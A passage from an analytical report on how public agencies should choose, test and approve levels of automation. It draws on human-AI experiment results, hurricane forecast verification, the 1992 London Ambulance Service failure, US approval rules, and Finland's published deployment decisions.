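The 2014 analysis compared more automation with less. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

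People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54.

One research team used the same experimental design for two tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

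In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as at the levels "recommends" and "acts after approval". On average, neither explaining the output nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. An agency therefore shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until it has tested them with its own staff.

In these results, human review added most where the AI was worse than the people, but an agency is most likely to buy a tool that is better than its staff. AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so agencies will more often use tools that outperform their staff. However, the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and the results varied too much for the average to predict what will happen in one control room. The researchers also often measured only accuracy on a laboratory task.

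Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people and AI would do better if each did only the parts of a task it was best at. Only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance, and the gain they showed, 0.22, was too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

### Experiments closer to public agencies

A few newer experiments used real officials or professional judgements. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly assigned analysts to receive case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Separately, they gave randomly chosen cases a suggested completion date. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while the suggested dates raised it by about 4.

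In the same agency, a tool that replaced human judgement did harm, while a much more modest one that supported it helped. However, the experiment measured punctuality, not how well the analysts decided the cases. An agency could also suggest dates without any AI, which is another reason to test the simple option first.

Experts can be better at correcting a machine's errors in one direction than in the other. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them that the score came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a person. A dispatch service should therefore measure separately how often its staff correct calls that the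 tool has ranked too high and too low, because a single overall rate could hide a serious weakness in one direction.

Other studies support combining separate judgements by people and AI, rather than having a person review the AI's. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compared assessments of 2,000 real job candidates by public managers and by AI, and found that combining the assessments may reduce ethnic bias. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems did best because people and AI made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out.

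This is compatible with the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found. In most of their experiments, a person made the final choice and could overrule a correct AI output. When judgements are pooled, one mistaken person is less able to overturn a correct answer. However, none of these newer experiments took place in an emergency control room, and doctors judging a written medical case don't have to worry that a caller will hang up or a patient will stop breathing while they think.

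### Counting errors in the dispatch service

The director can combine the trial results in a short calculation. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the dispatchers' catch rate and *w* the share of the tool's correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part covers the errors that dispatchers miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. Suppose *e* is 2%, *c* is 50% and *w* is 0.5%. Over 100,000 calls, about 100 days' work for the invented service, the tool makes 2,000 errors and dispatchers miss 1,000 of them. Dispatchers also wrongly change 490 of the 98,000 correct rankings, so 1,490 calls end up in the wrong category.

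After a year, the dispatchers may be clicking "approve" out of habit. If *c* falls to 10% and *w* to 0.1%, they miss 1,800 errors and introduce 98. The total of 1,898 is close to the 2,000 errors the tool would make alone, even though a person still approves every call.

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, meaning that dispatchers correct more calls than they spoil. Improving the tool can reverse this. If an update cuts *e* to 0.5% and the attentive dispatchers work exactly as before, they miss 250 errors and introduce about 498, for a total of 748, compared with 500 for the tool alone. Review that used to reduce errors now adds them, which would fit the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was better than people.

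The service could also have dispatchers review only some calls. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though its experiment did not test how well reviewers perform. Suppose the tool flags the 20% of calls where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 60% of its errors. Attentive dispatchers would then see 1,200 errors and correct 600, while spoiling 94 correct rankings. That would leave 1,494 errors, almost the same as when they review everything, with a fifth of the calls to review. But they would never see the other 800 errors, which occur on calls where the tool's confidence is higher.

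In theory, the pooled arrangement would do better still. The dispatcher and the tool would each choose a category without seeing the other's, and a supervisor would settle disagreements. If the dispatcher's and the tool's errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 80 calls in 100,000, and exactly one would be wrong on 5,840, or about 58 a day. A supervisor who got 90% of those 5,840 right would leave 584 errors, for a total of 664 including the 80 calls that both got wrong.

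| Arrangement | Assumptions | Wrong categories per 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers alone | 4% wrong | 4,000 |
| Dispatchers alone with better questions | 2.5% wrong | 2,500 |
| Tool alone | 2% wrong | 2,000 |
| Tool with habitual review | *c* = 10%, *w* = 0.1% | 1,898 |
| Tool with review of flagged calls | *c* = 50%, *w* = 0.5% on a fifth of calls | 1,494 |
| Tool with attentive review | *c* = 50%, *w* = 0.5% | 1,490 |
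| Separate rankings and a supervisor | Unrelated errors, supervisor 90% right | 664 |

The last figure is almost certainly too optimistic, because a garbled transcript or a caller who plays down their symptoms will mislead both the tool and the dispatcher. The dispatcher also has to rank every call from scratch, so the service saves no time.

All these totals depend on uncertain estimates. If the simulator trial contained 60 planted errors and dispatchers caught 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The total for attentive review would then be between 1,230 and 1,750. Dispatchers who know they are in a trial will probably check more carefully than on an ordinary night shift, so the director should give more weight to the higher total.

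### What the average leaves out

The formula gives every wrong category the same weight. Suppose 100 of the tool's 2,000 errors are cardiac arrests that it ranked too low. One team of dispatchers catches 95 of these and 905 of the other errors, while another team catches 10 and 990. Both teams have a catch rate of 50% and the same total of 1,490, but the first leaves five people in cardiac arrest waiting and the second leaves 90. The service should do the calculation separately for each kind of error and weight the results by harm. The weights can't come from the trial, so the director has to decide how many sprained ankles ranked too high are as bad as one heart attack ranked too low, and should record the answer.

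Errors on rare calls barely change a tool's overall error rate. If 50 calls in 100,000 involve carbon monoxide poisoning and the tool gets every one wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points. Even if the tool ranks all 50 correctly, its true error rate on such calls could be about 6%. To learn more, the service would need to collect old calls from other services or have actors make new ones.

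An average can also hide the harm from an outage. If the tool fails for one day in 100, the dispatchers have to rank that day's 1,000 calls without it. At their old error rate of 4%, they would make 40 mistakes. If they have lost practice and now get 12% wrong, they would make 120. Those 80 extra mistakes add only about 4% to the tool's total for the 100 days, but they all fall on one day. That could well be the day of a major storm, when power cuts are more likely and more people need an ambulance. The simulator trial can't measure this loss of skill, because the dispatchers in it learned their job before the tool arrived.

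Time is missing too. Callers wait while a dispatcher checks the tool's ranking, and the dispatcher could have spent those seconds on something else.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has unusually good evidence for comparing its staff with a machine, because it forecasts each storm's track and strength every six hours and, after the season, checks those forecasts against what the storms did. In 2025 it began using a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that staff tested new AI tools before using them for operational decisions, then added them to their other guidance. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC has used AI models in operations since late June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's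 model to some of its consensus aids, which blend the forecasts of several models.

At the working levels, the model's track is a recommendation, which a specialist considers alongside the other tracks before writing the official forecast. The figures below, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), therefore compare forecasts by people who had AI and other guidance with forecasts from one AI model alone.

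| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind's model |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days ahead | 49.2 nautical miles | 41.4 nautical miles |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 nautical miles | 173.1 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific track, 2 days ahead | 41.1 nautical miles | 38.7 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 111.9 nautical miles | 87.3 nautical miles |
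| Atlantic wind speed, 2 days ahead | 13.1 knots | 12.3 knots |
| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead | 20.4 knots | 21.9 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 2 days ahead | 10.3 knots | 11.5 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days ahead | 14.2 knots | 16.7 knots |

The model was usually better than the specialists at predicting a storm's path but worse at predicting its strength. The five-day comparisons include only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, so these comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

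The model's lead on track grew in 2026. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September it had beaten the official forecasts by as much as 30% on track at five days, but had only matched them on strength. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the model correctly forecast in October that Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, but the NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

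The NHC's main reason for not publishing the model's track unedited is consistency, though the case for doing so would be strong if only average track error mattered. A model can move a storm's predicted landfall back and forth every six hours, while forecasters prefer to adjust it gradually, because an official who has just ordered an evacuation can't easily reverse the order. Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lower track errors overall, but its predicted track jumped about. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who had compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

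Consistency is a good reason to edit the raw output, but the editing may not require a person. Using software to average the model's last few runs would also produce a steadier track. The NHC's published comparison of consistency for 2023 to 2025 covers several older models but not DeepMind's. A fair test would be to run a smoothed DeepMind track beside the official forecast for a season and ask emergency managers which one they could have planned with.

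Another reason to keep specialists is that the most dangerous cases are rare. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, accounted for only about 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 detected it more often than the computer guidance did. DeepMind's model ran for only part of the 2025 season, so this is weak evidence about how specialists compare with it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the NHC predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification before the storm hit Jamaica.

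The European weather centre's AI model shows how a good average on one measure can hide a failure on another. Lowry described its track forecasts in 2025 as similar in quality to DeepMind's. But its strength forecasts were worse than assuming that a storm would behave like past storms. A director who had tested only the track forecasts would have approved a model that badly underestimated the strength of hurricanes.

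Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that the specialist "becomes more important than ever", partly because an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The NHC could test that specific claim. Hogsett made a broader one, that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent and surpasses any individual model. The NHC's own 2025 track figures contradict this, which makes the agency's better arguments for human judgement harder to believe.

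The NHC could set different levels of automation for different tasks. It could publish the model's smoothed track unless a specialist changes it, and leave forecasts of storm strength and the wording of warnings to people. DeepMind itself refers the public to official agencies for warnings.

### Raising the level

Automating too little also harms people. If the invented service spent an extra year deciding while its dispatchers worked alone, it would misrank about 9,200 more calls than with the tool and attentive review. Few of those callers would know that a tool could have helped, so few would complain, whereas a death after a software error could lead to a lawsuit. A director who responds only to complaints and lawsuits will therefore automate too little.

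Removing reviewers who no longer review may also be justified. In the invented example, dispatchers who click through out of habit prevent only 102 errors in 100,000 calls. If approving each call still delays it by several seconds, the wait may harm some callers more than the corrections help others. The service could move those staff to answering calls, where they might save more lives. But it should first find out whether fewer calls per dispatcher or a better screen would restore the attentive review, which prevented 510 errors.

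The strongest reason for caution is that a higher level of automation can be hard to reverse. The service can raise the level in an afternoon, but if its experienced dispatchers leave and the new ones have never ranked a call by themselves, lowering it could take years. This is a reason to raise the level in small steps and have dispatchers practise regularly without the tool. It doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because the errors at the lower level continue while the service waits.

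The director can also choose different levels of automation for decisions that risk different mistakes. Every call could start in the second of the four urgency categories. The tool could move a call up after 20 seconds unless a dispatcher stopped it, but could move one down only after a dispatcher approved. A person in cardiac arrest would not have to wait for a free dispatcher to be moved up. The tool could still delay urgent calls by promoting too many others. If it moved a third of all calls into the top category, a person in cardiac arrest would have to wait behind people with sprained ankles, so the trial has to count promotions as well as errors.

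## Who reviews, who signs and who can refuse

So far, the director of operations in the invented ambulance service has bought the dispatch tool, run the trial and chosen the level of automation. If the director also signs the approval, one person will have proposed the change, checked it and accepted the risk to callers. Even an honest director may miss a flaw, because people who have spent a year on a project seldom look for reasons to stop it.

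### Four roles

A formal decision needs a proposer, who wants the change and prepares the case for it, and an independent reviewer, who had no part in choosing or building the tool. A named official must also sign a risk acceptance, which makes that official responsible for the risk that remains. A review body, which can be a board, panel or official, examines the proposal and can approve, limit or refuse it.

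| Role | In the invented service | What can go wrong if the proposer also does it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Control room manager | |
| Independent reviewer | A paramedic and a statistician from another service | Nobody finds the flaws the proposer overlooked |
| Person who accepts the risk | Director of operations | The person who gains from a launch decides how much danger callers should bear |
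| Review body | The service's board | Nobody can stop a project its sponsor believes in |

Combining other roles causes problems too. A reviewer who also accepts the risk has to defend that decision later, which gives them a reason to play down bad news. A board is unlikely to overrule a decision that its own chair signed.

Four separate roles are a lot for a small service to fill, so it makes sense to borrow a reviewer from a neighbouring service. But borrowing a reviewer didn't help the London Ambulance Service in 1991.

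### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

On the morning of 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service stopped using paper in its control room and began relying on a new computer system to choose ambulances. Calls disappeared and some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. By the following afternoon, staff had returned to a partly manual method.

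Managers planned this automation in a detailed specification for an almost totally automated system, and the service's Board approved the purchase in May 1991. The system tracked each ambulance's position and status and proposed the nearest free one. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the person who had taken the call could accept the proposal and send the ambulance. Specialist staff handled only the remaining calls. For most calls, the choice of ambulance had moved to "acts after approval" on the working levels.

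The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) explains how the approval went wrong. In 1990, consultants told the chief executive that even a ready-made system would take 19 months, and a custom-built one much longer. The chief executive still set a deadline of 8 January 1992, eleven months after the service advertised the contract, and did not discuss the deadline with the Board. The director in charge of the project never saw the consultants' report. Most suppliers questioned the deadline, and the project team told them it was not negotiable.

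The main technical evaluators were a contract analyst and a systems manager who had spent his career in the ambulance service and knew he would lose his job. The winning bid was £937,463, about £700,000 below the next one. It included only £35,000 for the dispatch software, which a small company called Systems Options would supply.

The systems manager of the Scottish Ambulance Service, who had previously worked with London's chief executive, then audited the selection. The auditor endorsed the choice and didn't mention the gap in price, but warned that writing new software was "a fundamental decision which requires management's explicit endorsement". Board members received the audit only after the meeting at which they approved the purchase. They also didn't see a reference from a fire service that doubted whether Systems Options could keep delivering on time, although it had arrived four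 days before the meeting.

Systems Options checked the quality of its own software. A consultancy offered to do this independently but got no reply, because the project team wanted to avoid the cost. In a March 1992 review, the service's new systems manager reported that the communications software was failing almost daily and that nobody had tested the whole communications network under full load. The Board had asked for this review but never received it. The chief executive used it in a report to the regional health authority, which oversaw the service. He wrote that further steps should wait for full testing, but also that there was "no evidence to suggest" the finished software would be unreliable.

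When the system went fully live, 81 reported faults were still open. On the service's own scale, two were rated as faults that would stop the system from operating, and 44 as faults that would give patients a poorer service.

The software needed nearly perfect information about where the ambulances were and what they were doing. When that information was wrong, it sent two ambulances to one patient or passed over the nearest crew. People still waiting for an ambulance rang again, and at the worst point calls took an average of about ten minutes to be answered. Staff could do little to correct the errors, because the service had removed the paper records and rearranged the control room. On 4 November the partly manual system crashed as well. A programmer had left in code that gradually used up the computer's memory, and nobody had tested the backup with the partly manual system.

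On 28 October 1992, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told the House of Commons that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992), but the inquiry found that the days had not been exceptionally busy. A written parliamentary answer of 6 November said that a project board had managed the work under a standard method called PRINCE (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry found that the service had not followed the method properly. Managers blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the system, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and considered it one cause among many. By the following February, Bottomley was speaking of "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

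The Board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned. In a radio interview, which Learning on Screen catalogues as *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he accepted responsibility but argued that the Board had acted properly by questioning managers, who had assured it that the system and staff were ready. That defence is only half convincing, because the managers it questioned were running the project and some of them also sat on the Board. The inquiry concluded that lines of accountability "looked secure on paper", but that the Board neither received nor sought enough information to do its job.

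The inquiry thought no software company could have delivered a workable system in the time allowed, so better review would not have rescued the project. But the inquiry also thought that a thorough independent review should have found many of the problems before they affected patients. No coroner's court concluded that a late ambulance had caused a death, but the delays may still have harmed patients.

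### The US civilian arrangement

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 gives US civilian agencies a process that would have closed some of London's gaps. It was still the governing policy in August 2026, when the federal personnel office issued its own interpretation.

Each agency head has to appoint a chief AI officer. The largest agencies also need a governance board, with a chair at deputy secretary level and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for law, privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity and budgets. Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency has to complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment and adds comments to it about any concerns or gaps. The person accepting the risk receives those comments and then signs.

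Sending the comments to the signer is the best part of this design, because officials who sign under M-25-21 can't easily say later that nobody told them. In London, several people knew about serious problems, but the Board, which could have acted on them, was unaware.

The power to refuse is much less clear. The reviewer can only comment. The board has to "coordinate and govern issues", but OMB doesn't require it to approve individual tools. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool if it lacks the minimum safeguards or the agency can't properly reduce its risks, but the memorandum doesn't name anyone to decide when risks can't be properly reduced. If the invented service followed these rules and the reviewer wrote that dispatchers had caught only 10% of the tool's errors, the signer could still sign and go ahead.

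The memorandum also does not stop the person who proposes a tool from signing off on it. Under the memorandum, agencies are to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk, and agencies are encouraged to pick officials who answer for the results of the work. These officials know the work and will bear the consequences if it goes badly, but they are also likely to have asked for the tool. The chief AI officer has a similar conflict, since that officer must both promote AI and oversee compliance with the rules that restrict it.

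Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, such as testing, for a tool. The officer can't delegate that decision, has to renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. An agency may therefore need a more senior official to approve skipping a test than to approve deploying a tool that did badly in it.

There is a good argument for letting lower-level officials sign for most uses. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses for 2025. If its deputy secretary spent two hours on each, they would take 430 hours, or almost eleven working weeks, and two hours is not long for a hospital tool. London's Board also shows that senior people don't necessarily know more. But the word "appropriate" is hard to apply, because OMB gives no scale for deciding which risks are too serious for a local manager to accept.

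### Approval that rises with the hazard

Aviation, health care and defence each have rules that make approval harder to get as the possible harm grows.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and also runs US air traffic control. Under its safety risk management process, a panel lists what could go wrong with a proposed change. It rates each hazard by how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is, and a grid converts the two ratings into low, medium or high risk. The managers responsible for the service must sign to accept the remaining risk, and they can't accept a high risk. Under an order first issued in 2005, a separate FAA office that oversees air traffic safety must also approve the controls for any hazard initially rated high risk. That office answers to the same administrator as the managers, which limits its independence.

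England's National Health Service uses a standard called DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software. The 2018 version requires each organisation to have a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The officer oversees a log of hazards and approves a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Senior management then authorises the deployment. The accompanying guidance rates risks from 1 to 5 and treats the highest as unacceptable. A clinician is well placed to see that a dropped "not" in "not breathing" could kill someone. But the officer usually works for the organisation that wants the software, and may have helped choose it.

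The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without further human input once switched on. With some exceptions, three of the department's most senior officials must approve these weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need.

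Under the directive, a working group also collects the information senior officials need, but those officials are "ultimately making the call", Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023). Testing is a separate step. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

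| Rules | Who reviews | Who accepts the risk | Who else can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Someone in the agency who did not develop the tool | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" | Unclear, except where safeguards are missing |
| FAA | A panel | Managers responsible for the service | A separate safety office, for hazards first rated high |
| DCB0160 | A clinical safety officer | Senior management | The safety officer, by withholding approval |
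| Directive 3000.09 | Testers and a working group | Three senior officials | Any one of the three |

Requiring approval from more senior officials doesn't always lead to more restraint. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive was partly "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who now had a clear procedure to follow. That clarity may be a good thing, since people are less likely to avoid a process they understand.

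The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. A defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. By contrast, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January the defence secretary told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

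Practice may also differ from the written rules. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, some of them for recognising targets, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding doesn't show that anyone skipped a senior review.

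### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

All these arrangements assume that the approving officials can make a tool safe enough by attaching conditions, and the commonest condition is that a person checks the output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this condition usually fails, and that relying on it protects the officials who approved the tool. The argument has six steps:

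1. Governments allow algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if people can notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes a faulty tool look safe without making it safer.
5. It also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.
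6. Leaders should therefore have to justify the tool with evidence, and then win democratic approval for it.

The first step rests on a survey of 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found the documents by searching legislation, news and academic work. Ten concern risk-scoring tools in US courts and child welfare, which Green chose because they were controversial. The survey shows that the condition is common, but it doesn't measure how common it is across all government uses.

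The third step matters most. Green cites police in London who judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges who often kept defendants in jail against advice to release them. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI do better on average than people alone. A tool and a reviewer who misses half of its errors may still do better together than the old system.

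So step three shows that an agency can't assume human review works, which is enough to support Green's demand for evidence. It doesn't prove that review is useless, and Green accepts that better designs may help, such as asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's.

The cases Green describes support the fifth step well. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. London's managers similarly blamed ambulance crews. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would shield leaders, because their presence makes it harder to ask whether the agency should have bought the tool at all.

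The remedy begins with a written justification. The agency first asks whether the tool is acceptable in principle, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The machine can do most or all of the work when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people should keep deciding unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions. The agency would test people and the tool together, ideally with members of the public first and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring the combination after launch.

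In 2022, Green found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before launch. M-25-21 now requires testing that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". An agency could read this as including its staff, but the memo doesn't explicitly require that. The simulator trial in the invented service would meet Green's standard.

The argument is weakest between its fifth and sixth steps, because the failure of front-line reviewers doesn't show that elected politicians will do better. Green asks agencies for experimental evidence that their reviewers can catch errors, but offers no comparable evidence that councils can recognise a bad tool.

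### Approval by elected bodies

Green's model for local government is a surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must give the City Council reports on the technology's planned uses, effects and rules. The city publishes the reports, and the council discusses them at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the process they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a draft, take public comments and answer them.

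The Cambridge ordinance gives the power to refuse to people the department does not employ, which is more independence than any of the civilian arrangements above provide. However, the ordinance covers surveillance, and Green describes its procedure, not its results. Elected bodies in several other US jurisdictions have refused technology by banning police face recognition, but voting to ban a whole category is easier than choosing between "recommends" and "acts after approval" for one control room.

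Elected ministers approved Robodebt without learning about its income averaging. A council that relies on the proposer's paper can make the same mistake, even if it votes in public and records the vote.

The most obvious objection is that the process takes time. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's approvals for weapons that shoot down drones were slow enough that its head, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo to reform them in November 2026. Delay would also do harm in an ambulance service. If a council vote added two months, the invented service would misrank about 1,500 more calls than it would with the tool and attentive review. That harm is real, but the service may use the tool for ten years, and a bad approval could do far more. Green would require the process only above some threshold of seriousness. A council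 could also let a senior official approve an urgent change for 30 days, after which the approval would lapse unless the council voted to keep it.

Councillors also lack expertise. Few could say whether 60 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate, and London's Board was no better equipped to judge dispatch software. But parts of the decision aren't technical. A statistician has no special claim to decide how much weight each kind of error should carry. The reviewer should establish how the tool and the staff perform together before the elected body decides whether that performance is acceptable.

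Secrecy is a harder problem in defence than in health care. Nine months after the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, it would not discuss its reviews of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Legislators have had to ask for basic information by letter. Senator Gallego (2026), for example, asked in June what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. A public vote on each weapon could reveal to an enemy how to defeat it, so democratic approval would more realistically come from a legislative committee in closed session.

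An ambulance service has much less to keep secret. It might withhold the exact phrases that move a call up the queue, since some callers would learn to use them. It has no comparable reason to withhold the level of automation, the trial results or the reviewer's criticisms. A supplier may call its test results a trade secret, but the service can refuse to buy on those terms.

A city council vote would be worthwhile before the invented service moves to "acts unless stopped" or "acts alone", because at those levels a wrong ranking can take effect before anyone has looked at it. At the lower levels, the service's own board is probably enough if people outside the management team hold most of the votes. In either case, the reviewer should send the full report directly to the voters at least a week before the meeting. London's Board had asked for the right review in 1992, but the report went no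 further than the chief executive.

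## What the written decision contains and who can read it

Most of the warnings about London's dispatch system were written down, but the people who could have acted on them did not see them in time. A decision record states the approved level of automation, the reasons, the evidence, the conditions and who decided. The agency also has to decide who may read the record and how long to keep it. Finnish law has regulated much of this since 1 May 2023.

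### Finland's deployment decisions

The Finnish parliament amended two laws. The first amendment, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023), sets the conditions for closing a case without a person checking and approving the outcome. The case must need no individual consideration, or an official must already have dealt with the part that does. The outcome must also follow from "processing rules". The second amendment, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023), defines these as rules that a person drew up in advance to steer automated processing.

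Neither amendment mentions machine learning, but the definition effectively excludes it, because a trained model turns inputs into outputs using values learned from data, not rules that someone wrote. The KEHA Centre, which supports Finland's employment services, read the law this way in *Automated decision-making* (2024), its decision to automate statements used in unemployment benefit cases. The automated process uses only rules-based logic.

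The KEHA Centre also cites the government's explanation that two kinds of cases qualify. In the first, the answer follows unambiguously from the law and the facts. In the second, the law leaves room for interpretation, but the authority always decides cases of that type the same way. This is broader than Germany's section 35a, which excludes discretionary decisions.

Before it starts automating, the authority must make a deployment decision that contains at least:

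- the reasons, including the conditions for deployment and the legal provisions that apply
- a list of the documents behind the decision
- the planned start date and the date of the decision
- who made the decision
- a contact for further information

The authority must make a new decision whenever a change requires it to reassess the conditions. It must keep each decision for at least five years, counted from the start of the calendar year after it stops using the procedure. If it stopped using a procedure in June 2027, it would have to keep the decision until at least the end of 2032.

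For at least five years after an automated case, a Finnish authority must also be able to show which rules were used to decide it and at which stages a person took part. Michigan's unemployment agency had no such record. Finnish authorities must publish the current deployment decision online and tell each person whose case was decided automatically where to find it.

### What Finnish agencies wrote

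The transport agency Traficom issued its *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* ("deployment decision on an automated decision procedure") on 29 October 2024. It covers the permits people need before taking a driving test or renewing a licence. The system checks applications against official registers and, in some cases, a doctor's electronic statement on the applicant's health. Traficom states that the process involves no individual consideration and no AI.

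Anyone can read the three-page decision and learn which director signed it, which laws apply, and that the automation had run since 2017 for renewals and 2018 for first licences. But the decision contains no error rate or test result. Under the heading for reasons, Traficom wrote only that the process meets the legal requirements and that the agency had carefully documented and tested it.

Two days later, Traficom gave the same reasons, word for word, for automating driving theory tests. The two decisions also share a passage stating that automated outcomes come with instructions for requesting a review. That makes sense for theory tests, where candidates can request one. But a few paragraphs earlier in the decision on licence permits, Traficom had written that the Driving Licence Act provides no such procedure.

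Traficom signed a third decision, about vehicle registration, on 20 November 2024 and wrote in it that the transition period for existing systems had not yet ended. But Finnish Customs gives the end of that period as 31 October. The text may have come from an earlier draft. Part of the automation had been running since May 2010.

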